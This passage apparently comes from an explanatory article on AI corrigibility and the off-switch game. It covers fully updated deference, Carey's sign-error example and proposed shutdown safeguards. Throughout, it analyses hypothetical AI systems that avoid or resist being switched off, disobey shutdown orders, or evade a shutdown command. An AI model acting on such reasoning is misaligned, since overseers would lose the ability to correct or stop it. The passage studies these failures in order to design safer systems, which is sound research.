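All four cases are equally likely. If the AI always waits, the user can't tell which code it has and does best by approving only on system 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the best AI defer less often.

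### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the off switch is the robot's only way to learn about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. This possibility is central to the problem of fully updated deference, an objection raised by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

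The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with a deliberately absurd example. An AI considers it equally likely that people want the universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue was wrong, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples.

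Suppose an AI has two hypotheses about which of two items people want. Making the right item is worth 1 and making the wrong one is worth 0, so guessing is worth 0.5 on average, as is making half of each. If the AI lets itself be switched off, people will pursue their own goals. Suppose the AI expects the result to be worth 0.7 whichever hypothesis is true. Being switched off is then better than guessing, which is the argument for deference.

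But the AI can also avoid being switched off, find out which item people want, and then make it, which is worth close to 1. It can resist before it has finished learning because it can foresee that it will learn enough later. It can keep asking people questions throughout, and each answer will help it choose between paperclips and staples. But no answer will lead it to conclude that people want neither, because it never considered that possibility.

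*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a milder version. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the person responds to the first proposal by telling the AI to switch off, the AI still has 99 rounds to find a better action, so it does nothing for now and proposes something else later. The AI disobeys the instruction to switch off, but it doesn't carry out the plan that the person rejected. Adding a third reply, "wait", mostly solves the problem, because a person who could say "wait" but chooses "off" is telling the AI that none of its other actions is worth trying either.

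Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, asks in the blog post what is wrong with an AI that stays on to observe, if observing is certain to be harmless. Yudkowsky answers that the AI will eventually stop exploring and act. It can do this while still uncertain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its doubts.

### Whether the fault lies in the uncertainty

Defenders of the proposal reply that the paperclip example is unfair because it gives what people really want a probability of zero from the start, and no learner could recover from that. If the true utility function is among the candidates and the AI interprets the evidence correctly, then once fully updated, it would resist being switched off only when that would be worse for people by their own values. A comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* describes such an AI as aligned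 but not corrigible, where corrigible means willing to let people correct it or switch it off. On this view, the problem is a bad prior, and giving the AI a single fixed goal would not help.

The reply is right about the example, but accepting it removes much of the proposal's appeal. Many researchers wanted a dependable off switch because they doubted that anyone could specify how to learn human values. If the AI defers only until it has learned what it can, the learning procedure must still give the right answer in the limit of infinite data. Uncertainty could still be useful for a while if that limit is far away, or if research on human error advances quickly enough to keep the AI's assumptions ahead of its abilities.

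Developers also need an accurate model of the raters, in addition to a prior that includes the truth. With a wrong model, as in the earlier example about length, an AI would converge on a wrong answer and lose its reason to defer at the same time. Similarly, according to a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, irrational people are mostly not a problem if the AI knows exactly how they are irrational.

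### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a more ordinary example of a wrong model. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes what the person wants. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. One AI in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54.

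The person's instructions can teach the faulty AI that θ is 1, but the more certain it becomes of this, the more it favours the damaging action. Telling it to shut down doesn't help, because it calculates that shutting down is worse. The AI is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases. Each of these loses 50, which reduces the average outcome by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The person can gain at most 2 in any case, so the average outcome is a loss whatever they do.

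The theorem about deference doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the AI's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey also considers a proposed safeguard in which the AI follows a person's suggestions for a while and starts choosing its own actions only if its model predicts those suggestions accurately. Suppose the AI can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it chooses for itself. It would predict the suggestions perfectly, pass the test and then do the wrong thing indefinitely.

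### The premise that divides them

Russell and Yudkowsky agree that an AI with a fixed, known goal won't want to be switched off. Yudkowsky also accepts that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, and that a perfect rule would produce an AI that acted well without an off switch. According to the blog post, their main disagreement is over whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct.

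Russell thinks this would require a prior that rules out nearly everything people might want. If the prior excludes the truth but includes something only 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky expects that any rule anyone can state today would leave the AI far from human values by the time more evidence was no longer worth gathering.

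For his figure, Russell assumes that the AI's final utility function is close to the true one. But nearly correct assumptions about a person don't guarantee this, as Skalse and Abate showed for discounting. Yudkowsky's claim is stronger because it covers every rule anyone can now state. Neither the paperclip example nor Carey's game establishes it.

A developer who doesn't want to depend on either view could make the off switch independent of the AI's beliefs about values. In Carey's game, forcing the AI to obey a shutdown command raises the expected value to 0.9, but the faulty AI avoids the place where the command works if it can. Carey therefore suggests a small shutdown module that developers can verify, and an AI that has no incentive to remove or avoid it even when its reward function is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives safety its own rewards,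 which rank strictly above the reward for the task. If developers specified those safety rewards correctly, the AI would have a reason to accept shutdown even after it had nothing left to learn from people.
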